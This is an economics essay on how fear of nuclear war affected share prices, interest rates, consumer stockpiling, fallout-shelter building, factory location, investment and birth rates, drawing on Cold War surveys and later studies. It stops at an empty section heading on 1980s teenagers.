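The Diff's *How Should You Trade a Nuclear War?* describes how a perfectly rational investor who cares only about his wealth would respond to the threat of war. If a nuclear war would make a country's assets worthless, and the chance of one rises from almost nothing to 10%, he should value those assets about 10% lower. By this rule, the fall in share prices on 23 October would mean that the chance of war rose by 2.63 percentage points. But the rule assumes that the investor can sell his shares and keep the money in something that a war would not destroy.

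Suppose that on Tuesday he owns a share that will be worth $100 on Friday if nothing happens. There is a probability $a$ that everyone is dead by then. There is a probability $p$ of a war that he survives, after which the share keeps a fraction $s$ of its value and cash keeps a fraction $m$ of its purchasing power. He can keep the share, or sell it for a price $P$ and keep the cash. Leaving risk aversion aside, he is indifferent when

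$$P\,[(1-a-p)+pm] = 100\,[(1-a-p)+ps].$$

Neither the share nor the cash is any use to him if he is dead, so annihilation adds nothing to the value of either. If annihilation is the only danger, $p$ is zero and the price is $100 whatever the value of $a$. Even a 90% chance of annihilation by Friday then gives him no reason to swap the share for cash.

When a survivable war is possible too, the price depends on both dangers. If that war would wipe out shares and leave cash intact, the formula becomes

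$$P = 100\left(1-\frac{p}{1-a}\right).$$

The fall in the price is then the chance of a survivable war, given that annihilation does not happen. A fall of 2.63% fits a 2.6% chance of a survivable war and no chance of annihilation, but it fits a 1.3% chance of a survivable war and a 50% chance of annihilation equally well. If a survivable war would leave shares with a quarter of their value and cash with half, the same fall implies a 10% chance of such a war, even with no risk of annihilation. Neither the fall nor the gap between big-city firms and the others is therefore enough to work out the chance of either outcome.

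An article at Econlib (2017) makes the same point in general terms, noting that share prices are relative prices. Barro extends it to a case where everyone survives but loses their property rights. In his model, a general default on all assets has the same effect on asset prices as the end of the world.

The investor could gain from selling only by spending the money before Friday. If he feared a 9% chance of annihilation and planned to spend everything at once, he would accept $91 for the share. But many others have more cash than they could enjoy spending in three days. They lose nothing by holding a share instead, so they would pay more than $91, and competition among them would keep the price close to $100. A week-long crisis gives people little time to spend more, unlike a fear of annihilation that lasts for years.

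Nobody can usefully bet on annihilation either. An investor who expects prices to fall can sell short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later for less. But Burdekin and Siklos note that an investor who won such a bet on full-scale nuclear war would probably be dead. Finer doubts that options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price, can be used to learn much about the fear of nuclear war, because even if the investor survived, there might be nobody left to honour them after the loss of New York and Chicago. According to The Economist's *Investors ignore world-changing events such as war, missile crisis, nuclear meltdown*, South Korean investors find it all but impossible to hedge against a nuclear attack from the North, and many prefer to ignore the possibility.

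Investors who expect to survive a war behave differently, because they have somewhere to put their money. Ferguson found that investors in London began to price in the Second World War at least one year, and perhaps three, before it started. They sold German and French bonds, moved money into gold and dollars, and drove up shares in the arms maker Vickers fivefold between 1933 and 1936. Their choice of hedge was partly wrong, since British shares rose 63% between September 1939 and May 1945 while American shares gained only 6% in sterling.

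In October 1962, share prices fell but Treasury yields did not change. Before the Iraq war of 2003, by contrast, Rigobon and Sack found in *The Effects of War Risk on US Financial Markets* that a rising risk of war lowered both, as one would expect if people moved from shares into safe government debt. American investors had no doubt that their government would survive that war.

In principle, short-term interest rates are a better measure of fear of annihilation. A lender who saw a 9% chance of it within four weeks, and who could otherwise enjoy spending the money at once, would want about 9.9% interest on a four-week loan. That is roughly 129% a year, but the yield on four-week Treasury bills did not rise. Either investors thought the chance was far lower, or they were holding money they did not want to spend within the month. Fear of a survivable war, which lowers yields, may also have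 offset the fear of annihilation.

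## What firms and households bought, built and moved

In the summer of 1950, Americans expected a war to cause shortages and cut their saving by more than half to buy cars, appliances and other goods. They did much less to protect themselves from a nuclear attack. About one household in fifty set up a fallout shelter, although in one survey more than half of respondents said they would build one if they had the space or the money. Firms also stocked up in 1950, but there is little sign that they moved because of the bomb, and nobody has properly tested whether the threat reduced their investment.

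### The buying wave of 1950

Hickman found in *The First Nine Months* (1955) that American retail sales rose 9% in July 1950, the first full month of the Korean War, while personal income rose only 2%. At annual rates, consumer spending rose by $14.1 billion over the third quarter and disposable income rose by $8.0 billion. Households made up the difference by cutting their saving by 60%, which implies that their saving fell from about 5% of disposable income to about 2%.

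Time's *Marching Orders* reported that department-store sales rose 21% in one week. It described a telephone operator in Massachusetts who spent all her savings on a piano and a sewing machine, though she could use neither. Other people hoarded food. According to Time, a man in Michigan who tried to exchange a bag of caked sugar admitted he had another 250 pounds left over from the Second World War.

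Theory predicts a sudden fall in saving if people fear annihilation. But what Americans bought suggests that they expected to survive a war and face shortages. The table, based on Hickman's figures, shows the share of disposable income they spent in different kinds of shops.

| Share of disposable income (%) | Apr–Jun 1950 | Jul–Sep 1950 | Oct–Dec 1950 | Jan–Mar 1951 | Apr–Jun 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
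| All retail stores | 71.2 | 74.0 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 66.6 |
| Car dealers | 13.4 | 14.3 | 12.2 | 13.1 | 11.1 |
| Appliance and radio shops | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Grocery stores | 13.1 | 13.2 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 13.2 |
| Restaurants and bars | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

Spending rose most on durable goods, which had been the hardest to find during the Second World War. Spending on services, which nobody can stockpile, grew only in line with income. The share of income spent at restaurants and bars fell slightly, whereas we might expect it to rise among people who think they have little time left.

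The timing also suggests that fear of shortages drove the buying. Retail sales fell from September to November, as United Nations forces advanced through Korea, and jumped again in January 1951, after China had entered the war and driven them back. Sales fell once more in February and March, when shoppers could see that the shops were well stocked. Yet expectations of a world war peaked in March. If fear of war itself had driven the buying, it should have continued then. New limits on consumer credit may explain part of the autumn fall, but Hickman notes that sales of nondurable goods, which the limits could hardly have affected, also fell.

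The 60% fall in saving also overstates the change in behaviour, because it excludes the durable goods that Hendershott and Peek count as saving. Each wave lasted only a few months and households rebuilt their bank balances afterwards, so the waves largely disappear from the annual figures that Slemrod used.

Firms bought heavily too. Manufacturers' new orders rose 16% in July 1950. In the last quarter of the year, when consumers were buying less and most Americans expected a world war, firms outside farming added to their stocks at an annual rate of $13.7 billion, three times the previous quarter's rate. Hickman could not tell how much of this was speculation on shortages and how much was restocking after a rush of customers.

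### Consumers during the Berlin and Cuban crises

There was no comparable wave in October 1962. In a spot check of New York two days after Kennedy's address, department stores reported normal sales and no panic buying of goods that might run short in a war, according to a contemporary report reproduced in Realtime1960s' *Life Stays Mostly Normal in NYC Amidst Cuban Crisis*. New Yorkers did buy more newspapers. The press described runs on supermarkets in some other places, including Los Angeles, but we can't tell from those stories how many households stocked up.

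Official retail figures are not much help. The Federal Reserve's *Monthly Department Store Sales and Stocks, by Departments* (1963) gives sales by calendar month, so a few days of unusual shopping in late October would hardly show. Department stores also sold mainly clothes and household goods, while frightened people would have gone to grocery stores.

Surveys of consumer confidence covered both crises. The University of Michigan's *Index of Consumer Sentiment* combines answers about people's own finances, business conditions and whether it is a good time to buy large household goods. The university's *Components of the Index of Consumer Sentiment* separates people's views of the present from their expectations.

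| Quarter | Overall index | Present conditions | Expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 1961 | 92.5 | 91.6 | 98.8 |
| July–September 1961 (Berlin crisis) | 99.2 | 100.9 | 99.2 |
| October–December 1961 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 97.5 |
| January–March 1962 | 99.9 | 101.5 | 104.1 |
| April–June 1962 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 97.2 |
| July–September 1962 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 94.1 |
| October–December 1962 (Cuban crisis) | 95.0 | 96.2 | 99.9 |
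| January–March 1963 | 98.4 | 103.9 | 100.6 |

Confidence rose in both crisis quarters, including by almost seven points in the summer of 1961, when Kennedy was telling families to prepare for nuclear war and expectations of a world war were rising. The six-point fall in the next quarter is weak evidence of a delayed reaction, because the index moved by an average of 4.6 points a quarter between 1960 and 1963. The quarterly figures for 1962 are too coarse to show much about a crisis that lasted a week, especially if most of the interviews took place after it ended.

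The expectations column is more interesting, because the survey asks about business conditions up to five years ahead. Someone who seriously expected a nuclear war within five years should have given a gloomy answer. Perhaps people assumed there would be no war when they answered, since forecasting business conditions after one would have seemed pointless.

It should be possible to check this with individual survey answers. The University of Michigan Survey Research Center's *Survey of Consumer Attitudes and Behavior, Fall 1961* (1992) asked people about their buying plans, the Cold War's effect on taxes and the economy, and the chance of a major world war soon. Comparing the buying plans of people who expected war with those of people who didn't would be a better test than any national average. The survey was also taken when fear was near a peak, while Russett and Slemrod's surveys came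 at the very end of the Cold War.

### The shelter boom

Kennedy urged families to prepare for a nuclear attack in a televised speech about Berlin on 25 July 1961. A fallout shelter would not save people from a direct hit, but it might protect those farther from the explosion against radioactive dust. Bishop reports in *The Struggle to Sell Survival* that the number of government-approved regional shelter dealers rose from 51 to 351 between July and December. Many more firms sold shelters without approval, including a Las Vegas swimming-pool company that turned one of its pool designs upside down to make a shelter.

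The shelter boom faded within months. By May 1962, a Chicago manufacturer who had done record business the previous September said the market was dead. An estimated 600 shelter companies eventually went bankrupt.

Nobody knows exactly how many shelters Americans built, partly because some owners kept theirs secret. The figures also depend heavily on what counts as a shelter. Bishop cites a *Consumer Reports* estimate that dealers sold 200,000 kits in 1961 and 1962, or one for every 265 households, but the estimate appeared in the January 1962 issue, so it can't cover most of the second year. Government records of shelters built with federally guaranteed loans show about 950 in September 1961, 1,224 in October and 894 in November. These counts are the most reliable, but they leave out everyone who paid another way.

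A national survey from mid-1963 implies a much higher total of more than a million households. *Some Public Views on Civil Defense Programs* (1964), by Nehnevajsa, Brodie and colleagues, reports that 2.2% of the 1,433 people surveyed said they had set up their own shelter. That is only 31 people, but sampling error alone can't explain a gap this large. Some people built shelters without a kit, and others probably used the word loosely. For example, 1.5% of renters said they had set up a shelter, though few can have dug one in their landlord's garden.

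For *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (1964), Levine and Modell's team at Columbia University surveyed nine communities in the north-eastern United States in early 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, and interviewed people in 76 homes that reportedly had shelters. Some of these households had only designated part of the house as a shelter. A quarter of the shelters had cost less than $100, and only half fully met the government's structural standards. Thirteen had ventilators and eight had radiation detectors. Few owners were very confident that their shelter would save them.

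### Wanting a shelter and building one

The same survey shows how few people went from approving of shelters to building one. The table combines it with the national figures.

| What people said or did | Share (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Would "definitely" or "probably" build a shelter, given space or money | Over 50 | Levine and Modell |
| Had seriously considered building one, among those without | About 20 | Levine and Modell |
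| Were still seriously considering it in early 1963 | 8 | Levine and Modell |
| Had taken any action to prepare for an attack (national) | 12 | Levine and Modell |
| Had set up a shelter (national) | 2.2 | Nehnevajsa and colleagues |

Even families that had made plans often did not build a shelter. Levine and Modell searched building inspectors' files for families who had taken out a shelter permit or had otherwise planned to alter their property during a crisis. Of the 79 they found, 43 said they had built a shelter.

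By the standards of economic theory, shelters were a bargain. Jones values avoiding a 1% risk of death at more than a year's GDP per head, which was about $3,000 in 1961. Suppose a family of four saw a 15% chance of nuclear war within five years, which is Finer's estimate for calm periods, and thought a shelter would raise each person's chance of surviving it by 20 percentage points. The shelter would lower each person's risk of death by three percentage points, worth $36,000 to the family by Jones's standard. A widely advertised steel kit cost $725. Americans were poorer in 1961 and may have put a lower price on safety, but even a tenth of $36,000 is about five times the kit's price.

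By the same arithmetic, the family could reasonably turn down the kit only if they thought it raised each person's chance of survival by less than half a percentage point. Most people did not describe so small a benefit to Levine and Modell. While 35% thought their neighbours would have at least an even chance of surviving an attack, 71% thought so if the neighbours were in shelters.

People most often gave cost as their reason for not building a shelter. In an early-1960s survey described in Gizmodo's *How Americans of the 1960s Really Felt About Nuclear*, 67% agreed that shelters cost more than most families could afford. The government guaranteed loans for shelters, but Time's *Civil Defense* reported that most banks were reluctant to lend. A St. Louis contractor told the magazine that at least 80% of his shelters went into homes worth $50,000 to $100,000, very expensive at the time. Many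 people also lived in flats or had no land to build on.

But cost can't be the whole explanation, because cheap precautions were rare too. A family could store water and tinned food in the cellar for a few dollars, yet only 12% of Americans had done anything to prepare. In Levine and Modell's survey, poorer people favoured shelters more than richer people, who could more easily afford them. Less educated people also favoured shelters more, while those who knew most about nuclear weapons favoured them less.

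Many buyers did not trust the product. James Byrne, a Detroit plywood dealer whose story Bishop tells, bought kits that two men could supposedly assemble in two to four hours. His workmen took ten hours, and filling the walls with sand to meet government standards would have taken another ten. Byrne spent $20,000 on advertising and offered his salesmen $100 for each shelter they sold, but they sold none. Contractors who built shelters themselves had more success. One in Orlando sold two a day at $2,195 each, and one in Boston turned away customers who wanted work to start the next day. So there was some real demand, but bad kits and dubious salesmen did not meet it.

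Bishop goes further, arguing that Americans were rejecting the idea of buying survival as a private consumer good. Customers accused salesmen of profiteering and warmongering, and one father asked why he should borrow money to bury his family. The evidence for these objections comes largely from salesmen's memories and from letters to civil-defence officials, and people who write to officials are not a fair sample of the public. Survey answers support a milder version of the argument. In the nine communities, 57% of people wanted public shelters, and Levine and Modell inferred that most thought the government should pay for protection. If people expected the government to build shelters, waiting was cheaper than building their own.

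Some people also dreaded what they would find when they came out, which would lower the value of surviving. But the survey described by Gizmodo suggests that only a minority would have preferred not to survive. When asked about an attack that killed most of their friends and neighbours, 30% agreed that they would not want to live through it and 64% disagreed.

### Did more frightened people build?

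Fear made people more interested in shelters. People still thinking of building one were more worried about war, and thought it more likely and closer, than people who had dropped the idea. Among those who had dropped it, about as many mentioned the easing of world tension as mentioned the expense. However, Levine and Modell also found that asking people about war made them more favourable to shelters, so the influence may run both ways.

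Actual danger mattered less. Shelters were most popular in the survey's lowest-risk town, where 16% of people thought their community was in certain or great danger of being a target, compared with 80% in the highest-risk town, next to a bomber base. Nationally, Nehnevajsa and colleagues found that only 0.9% of people in the largest metropolitan areas had a shelter, compared with 2.8% in other metropolitan areas. This could be because people in big cities lived in flats, or because they thought a shelter would be useless under a direct hit.

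Parents worried more about war than childless people, but they were less likely to favour shelters, even at the same level of worry. People who built shelters differed from others mainly in being well-off homeowners who thought individuals could do something about the threat. Fiske found a similar obstacle to political action in her review of research up to the 1980s. Most people did nothing about nuclear war, and there was no evidence that they expected their actions to make a difference.

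The Cuban crisis was the last real test of the shelter market. The day after Kennedy's address, Byrne put his display shelter on a truck, cut the price by $100 and drove it around shopping centres and car parks. Many people looked at it, but nobody bought it, and he eventually gave it away. A shelter that took days to install was little use in a crisis that might be over in a week, but that can't explain why the market did not recover afterwards. By the spring of 1963 far fewer Americans expected a world war, and most of the interest in shelters had probably gone.

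### Moving out of the target area

Planners wanted factories to leave the cities. In 1948 Tracy Augur, a past president of the American Institute of Planners, declared that dispersal was the only defence against atomic weapons (Robert Fogelson, *Downtown*, quoted in Market Urbanism, *Terrorism and cities, then and now*, 2011). In August 1951 the Truman administration adopted an industrial dispersion policy. It asked firms to build new plants outside likely target areas, but did not ask them to move existing ones. It also told officials to consider location when they awarded defence contracts, loans and tax relief.

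The tax relief let a firm deduct the cost of a plant from its taxable profits over five years instead of the plant's normal life. For a $100 plant with a normal life of 25 years, a 50% tax rate and a 5% interest rate, the faster deductions are worth about $15. That is a generous subsidy, but for firms that took the polls seriously, the risk of destruction would have been a larger reason to move. In the earlier example of a thirty-year plant, a 3.2% yearly risk of destruction cuts the plant's value from $110 to $77, so a completely safe site would be worth $33 more. No real site was completely safe, and many firms must have thought a city's workers, suppliers and customers were worth the risk.

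Many companies still had their headquarters in target cities in 1962, thirteen years after the first Soviet atomic test. Nearly two-thirds of the firms in Finer's sample had theirs in the ten largest urban areas. Headquarters may have been slower to move than factories, though, and a firm that stayed in Manhattan might have been building all its new plants elsewhere.

Many factories did move to the suburbs and the South in these years, but they had other good reasons to go. Land was cheaper there, single-storey plants needed more of it, and new roads made it easier to reach. The tax relief makes the motive even harder to identify, since a firm could take the subsidy without fearing an attack. Hickman lists the same kind of relief among the general incentives for defence-related investment during the Korean War. Market Urbanism describes the nuclear threat as at most a minor factor in the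 decentralisation of American cities.

Glaeser and Shapiro (2002), in *Cities and Warfare*, reached a compatible conclusion from a wider range of evidence. They found that war can change a city greatly, as it did Berlin in the Second World War, but that more often neither war nor terrorism changed the shape of cities significantly. They argue that violence can affect cities in opposite ways, because a city is an obvious target, which gives people a reason to spread out, but it can also be easier to defend, and attacks on transport make it more useful to live close together.

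Only the first of these effects applies to nuclear war, because crowding together does not protect people from a hydrogen bomb. The nuclear threat should therefore have spread cities out more than other threats did, which is consistent with a small average effect across wars and terrorism. A difference-in-differences study could compare likely target cities with similar cities that were unlikely targets, before and after the Soviet test of 1949. If both kinds of city spread out equally fast, cars and cheap land are the better explanation. If target cities spread out faster, fear or the dispersion policy probably contributed.

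The hydrogen bomb also weakened the case for moving. The policy was to put plants some miles from likely targets, which made sense against Hiroshima-type atomic bombs. But hydrogen bombs could destroy a much larger area and spread fallout over hundreds of miles. A firm that understood this might have stayed in the city even if it was more afraid than before.

### Vaults and insurance

Firms could protect their records much more cheaply than their factories. In 1951 a mushroom grower named Herman Knaust opened Iron Mountain Atomic Storage in a disused iron mine in New York State. Banks and other companies rented vaults there for copies of their records, and some large firms, including Standard Oil of New Jersey, prepared emergency headquarters on the site. These firms were planning for a survivable catastrophe, since a bank's list of depositors is useful after a war only if there are still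 depositors and a court to enforce their claims. The vaults also protected against fire and flood, so some customers may not have been worried about a Soviet attack.

Firms could not insure their buildings against nuclear attack with ordinary insurance. The standard American fire policy had excluded losses from enemy attack since 1943, because a war could produce more claims at once than insurers could pay. The exclusion is older than the atomic bomb, so it isn't evidence that insurers became more afraid during the Cold War. In the late 1950s insurers added clauses about nuclear reactions and radiation, but by then they also had civilian reactors to worry about. The lack of insurance matters for investment because owners had to bear the whole risk of a plant's destruction in an attack.

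### Did firms invest less?

In theory, fear of nuclear war should have made firms build fewer long-lived plants. We can't use national investment totals to test this, because the events that frightened people also brought military orders, which encouraged investment. Hickman found that in 1951, when fear peaked, industries related to defence were generally expanding while others were contracting.

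The best-known estimates of how geopolitical risk affects investment come from *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (Caldara and Iacoviello, 2022). The paper builds a monthly index from the share of newspaper articles that discuss wars, terrorism, military build-ups and threats of them. One version starts in 1900 and uses three American newspapers; another starts in 1985 and uses ten newspapers. The longer index jumps during both world wars, at the start of the Korean War and during the Cuban missile crisis.

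Caldara and Iacoviello found that American investment tends to fall after their geopolitical risk index rises. It falls more in industries more exposed to geopolitical risk, and firms whose managers talk more about such risks with investors also invest less. This is good evidence that the prospect of conflict discourages investment. But the investment estimates start in the mid-1980s, so they miss every major nuclear crisis. The largest movements in the index since then came from the Gulf War, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. American firms had reason to worry about oil prices, terrorism and lost customers in those years, but little reason to expect their factories to be destroyed.

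A researcher could use the index's separate category for nuclear threats on its own. It would track public alarm more closely than the Doomsday Clock does. But articles about nuclear threats are most common during crises that also raise the chance of conventional war and higher military spending, so the category would only partly separate nuclear fear from those other factors.

No published study seems to isolate the effect of nuclear fear on business investment. A good test would compare spending on buildings with spending on short-lived equipment within the same firm, because a firm's projects share its managers, its credit and most of its prospects. Raising the yearly risk from Finer's 3.2% for calm periods to his 5.6% for tense ones lowers the value of a thirty-year plant by about 21%, but that of a three-year machine by only 5%. When fear rises, firms should therefore cut spending on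 buildings more than on equipment, and make larger cuts in likely target areas than elsewhere. The test would have to exclude defence contractors, because their orders rise in the same crises.

Comparing investment in target areas with investment elsewhere would show whether firms feared a war that some of their plants would survive. It would not detect fear of annihilation, which gives a firm no reason to prefer one site to another. Comparing investment in buildings with investment in equipment could detect both fears, but changes in interest rates also affect buildings more than equipment. This would be a serious problem in the early 1980s, when fear of war and real interest rates were both high. The Berlin crisis of 1961 would be easier to interpret, if enough firms' records from that year still exist.

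## Births and plans for children

Having a child is a commitment of about twenty years, so people who expected a nuclear war had a reason to put it off, but there is little evidence that many did. Americans had unusually large families in the same decade that up to three-quarters of them expected a world war, and a study of births after the Cuban missile crisis found no nationwide effect. In the 1980s many teenagers said the nuclear threat influenced their plans, but nobody seems to have checked whether they later had fewer children.

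In theory, fear of annihilation should discourage births less than factory building, because parents pay for a child gradually. Suppose a couple expects to enjoy a child's company equally over thirty years, pays equal costs over the first eighteen, and discounts the future at 1% a year. A 1.9% yearly risk that the whole family dies cuts the value of the child's company by 24% and the expected costs by 16%. To justify the costs, the child's company would then have to be worth about 10% more than it would without the risk, or 31% more if the couple had to pay everything at birth.

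This arithmetic leaves out the dread of having a child who might die in a war, which may matter more to parents than the money. Fear of a survivable war could lower births, because it is hard to flee with a baby, or raise them, because grown children can support their parents in a ruined economy.

### The baby boom

At 1950 birth rates, an American woman would have had about 3.1 children over her lifetime. By 1957 the figure was above 3.6. The boom had causes other than fear of war, and might have been larger without that fear, so the increase does not show that fear had no effect or that it encouraged people to start families.

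The baby boom also began before nuclear weapons existed. Bellou, Cardia and Lewis (2025), in *From Bust to Boom*, date it from the late 1930s through the 1950s. They link both the boom and the 1960s fall in births to how severely the Great Depression had hit each county.

The economist Matthias Doepke and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2015, which Inoue and Igarashi (2023) summarise in *The far-reaching effects of bombing on fertility in mid-20th century Japan*. During the Second World War, American women took the jobs of men who had gone to fight, and many kept working afterwards. Younger women looking for their first jobs after the war had to compete with returning soldiers and these experienced women. Many could not find work and had more children instead. If this is right, birth rates could have risen in the 1950s whatever people thought about the Soviet Union.

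Changes during the boom also don't settle whether fear of war lowered birth rates. Between 1951 and 1957, the share of Americans expecting a world war fell by half and birth rates rose, as expected if fear had been holding them down. But birth rates then fell to about 2.9 children per woman by 1965, even though fewer people expected war in the mid-1960s than in the early 1950s.

The end of the Cold War fits the theory better. The birth rate rose from about 1.8 children per woman in 1983 to 2.0 in 1989, while the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years fell from 52% to 29%. However, many women who had postponed children in the 1970s were having them by then, and immigration was also raising the rate.

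### Nine months after the missile crisis

A child conceived during the Cuban missile crisis, between 22 and 28 October 1962, was due in the second half of July 1963. *Reproductive Behaviour at the End of the World* (Raschky and Wang, 2012) used a difference-in-differences design to test whether births around that time changed more in the American states where people faced a greater risk of death.

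They measured that risk by distance from Cuba, since Kennedy had told Americans that some of the missiles could reach Washington and cities in the south-east. They also used the number of military installations in a state, because the Soviet Union was likely to attack them.

The military historian Lawrence (2018), in *We Will Bury You, Part Dva*, lists findings that the crisis had no effect on fertility on average, but that births surged eight to ten months later in states that were closer to Cuba and had more military installations. The published article, *Reproductive behaviour at the end of the world* (2017), reports in its abstract that births fell in states farther from Cuba, whereas the 2012 abstract reports that they rose in states closer to it.

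Both descriptions could fit the same estimate. Suppose the change in births was two percentage points higher in Florida than in Oregon. Births might have risen by 2% in Florida and stayed the same in Oregon, or stayed the same in Florida and fallen by 2% in Oregon. A difference-in-differences estimate gives only the difference between the states. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know how many babies would have been born in each state in the summer of 1963 without the crisis, which is hard to estimate because American birth rates were already falling.

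The abstracts give the direction of the effects but not their size. The effects are unlikely to have been large, because the public phase of the crisis lasted only a week, or 23% of a month. If couples in a state conceived 20% more children than usual that week, births in a single month could rise by at most 4.6%. The real rise would be smaller, because pregnancies vary in length, which would spread the extra births over several weeks. In a state with 1,000 births a month, chance alone typically moves the monthly total by about 3%, so an effect of this size would be visible only in large states or in an average over many small ones.

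### Near-certain death or life in the ruins

In 2012 Raschky and Wang suggested that people facing a high risk of death may stop caring about the future and have more sex without worrying about pregnancy. The 2017 article adds that people who expect to live through the aftermath of a catastrophe have fewer children. This resembles the distinction between annihilation and survivable catastrophe, except that here expecting annihilation makes people careless about having children rather than unwilling to invest in them.

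This explanation requires people to have been extremely frightened. Finer's model puts the chance of nuclear war in an average crisis at 9%, and he assumed a 50% chance of surviving such a war. A couple with those beliefs would see a 4.5% chance of dying. That would lower the expected burden of an unplanned child by only 4.5%, which is a weak reason to risk having one. Couples in Florida may have been far more afraid, but no national survey measured their fear during the crisis.

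A simpler explanation is that frightened couples wanted to be close to each other. Psychologists have proposed this to explain why births sometimes rise after disasters, and it doesn't assume that anyone expected to die. It would explain extra births in the most exposed states but not fewer births far from Cuba, though it's not clear that births there fell.

Distance from Cuba is also a poor measure of whether people expected to survive. Soviet bombers and long-range missiles threatened New York and Chicago whatever happened in Cuba, and Americans had long expected the largest cities to be hit first. Shares of Florida and Texas firms did fall unusually far after Kennedy's address, which gives the distance measure some support. The number of military installations may be a better measure, since most people Levine and Modell surveyed in a town next to a bomber base knew it was a likely target.

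### Other differences between the states

The states nearest Cuba are all in the South, so anything else that changed births in the South in 1963 could look like an effect of the missiles. Roughly 200,000 Cuban refugees had reached the United States since 1959, and many had settled in Florida. Births are also more seasonal in the South than in the North, with more of them in late summer. A reliable comparison has to allow for a different seasonal pattern in each state, or the usual late-summer rise in Southern births could be mistaken for an effect of the October crisis.

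Births in states with many military bases are harder to interpret because the crisis moved soldiers around. Lawrence writes that his father was sent to Florida with units that would have landed in Cuba in the first wave. Deployments like this separated couples in October and reunited them weeks later, which could have lowered births in one month and raised them in the next, even if nobody thought about death.

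Controlling for regional differences can reverse a state-level result, as Brodeur and Kattan (2021) report for one finding about the baby boom in *World War II, the Baby Boom and Employment*. Having data from fifty states doesn't solve this problem, because neighbouring states have similar economies, weather and populations, and all fifty went through the same crisis.

People are also quick to believe stories about babies born nine months after a famous event. A well-known example is the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which had no effect on birth rates, as the Population Reference Bureau explains in *Why We Don't Expect a Baby Boom After 9/11*. Such stories persist because on any date at least one hospital in an area will report an unusual number of births. A careful study can avoid picking out one hospital but still find a pattern by chance if it looks at several months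 and more than one measure of exposure.

Researchers could test the result by repeating the comparison for years with no crisis, as Finer did with share prices on 1,000 trading days. If births in states near Cuba rose as much in the summers of 1962 or 1964, the crisis was not the cause. They could also look at births nine months after the Berlin crisis of 1961, when distance from Cuba should have made no difference but military bases should still have mattered. Nobody seems to have replicated the study, so its result for particular states is best treated as a hypothesis. The lack of an average effect is more believable, partly because it needs no explanation.

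### Bombing, terrorism and storms

Studies of other dangers have found effects on births in both directions. Inoue and Igarashi studied towns and villages in Japan's Kinki region, around Osaka, Kyoto and Kobe, that American bombers spared when they attacked the cities. They tested whether birth rates changed more between 1935 and 1947 in places near badly bombed cities.

Bombing affected later births in towns up to at least 15 kilometres away. Severe raids on a nearby city raised the birth rate in 1947, while minor raids lowered it. Inoue and Igarashi used the bombers' flight path to separate fear from other effects of the raids, since the route determined where people were most frightened. They concluded that intense fear of air raids increased births after the war.

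This design is stronger than the comparison of American states, because residents had not chosen to be under the flight path. But by 1947 the war had been over for two years. Fear may have reduced births while it lasted, with couples postponing children until it was safe. The study has no birth rates from the war years, so it can't rule this out. Inoue and Igarashi also consider the opposite possibility, that people reminded of death turn to traditional values such as raising a family. People who fled the bombed cities may also have raised birth rates, if many were young couples who settled in nearby towns.

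Terrorism is a closer comparison for a danger that lasts for years. Claude Berrebi and Jordan Ostwald used data on about 66,000 attacks in 170 countries from 1970 to 2007 and found that births fell after terrorism increased. Medical Xpress' *Terrorist attacks decrease fertility levels, says new research* (2014) reports 18,000 fewer children for every million women two years after a large increase (one standard deviation) in attacks, or 0.018 children per woman. The article also gives the effect as 0.018%, which doesn't match. In a country where women have four children on average, a fall of 0.018 children per woman is just under half a percent.

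Berrebi and Ostwald attribute the fall in births to stress, poor health and uncertainty about jobs and wealth. Almost everyone in these countries expected to survive, so the result is evidence about survivable dangers. But a country with growing terrorism often has other problems, and even a careful comparison over time may not fully separate their effects from those of terrorism.

The evidence on short alarms is mixed. Lawrence's list includes studies that found more births in Oklahoma County after the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, and in New York after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. *The Fertility Effect of Catastrophe* (Evans, Hu and Zhao, 2007) found fewer births after severe storm warnings in counties on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. The reason may simply be that people are told to board up the house or leave when a severe hurricane is coming. The Cuban crisis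 might have been different, since most families had little to do that week except wait at home.

### Fear of radiation after Chernobyl

The clearest cases of fear reducing births involve radiation. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. *Reduction in live births in Japan* (Körblein, 2021) describes a fall in births in several European countries, including Greece, Italy, Sweden and Hungary, in the first three months of 1987. Researchers generally attributed the fall to anxiety rather than to the radiation itself.

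After the Chernobyl reactor exploded, some couples avoided conceiving, and some women ended pregnancies they had wanted. The dates of the missing births help to distinguish these choices. Pregnancy lasts about 266 days from conception, so babies due before 17 January 1987 had already been conceived when the reactor exploded. Abortions are a likely reason for any shortfall in births before that date. Missing births in February and March could reflect either choice. In 1987 the Greek epidemiologist Dimitrios Trichopoulos and colleagues estimated from the shortfall in births that women in Greece had ended about 2,500 wanted pregnancies, although the radiation there was too weak to justify ending them.

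Nearer the reactor, the effect of fear on births is harder to separate from the effect of economic hardship. *Reproductive Effects of Exposure to Low-Dose Ionizing Radiation* reports that birth rates fell in the contaminated regions and that people there worried about malformed babies, but these regions also suffered heavy economic losses.

By contrast, abortions did not rise significantly in Japan's Fukushima prefecture after the nuclear accident of March 2011, according to the *Study Protocol for the Fukushima Health Management Survey*. In December 2011, births in Fukushima and nearby prefectures were 9.1% lower than expected. Körblein suggests that radiation had killed embryos soon after conception, but disruption and stress from the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March seem a likelier cause. The disaster killed thousands of people and drove many others from their homes, and nearly all babies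 born that December were conceived after it. Some of the prefectures with the most radiation were also among those the tsunami hit hardest.

Fear of radiation affected some Japanese mothers' plans for more children. *Postpartum Mental Health of Mothers in Fukushima* reports that 14.8% gave it as a reason for not wanting another pregnancy in 2012. By 2018 the figure had fallen to 0.5%.

These parents feared that radiation would harm a particular baby, and they could avoid that harm by not having the baby or by waiting. Someone who fears nuclear war can't make it less likely by staying childless, and there is no date after which the danger will have passed. The American fallout scare of 1959, when parents worried about radioactive milk, is a better parallel to Chernobyl than the missile crisis is. Researchers could test whether births fell more where milk was more contaminated.

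### What teenagers said in the 1980s

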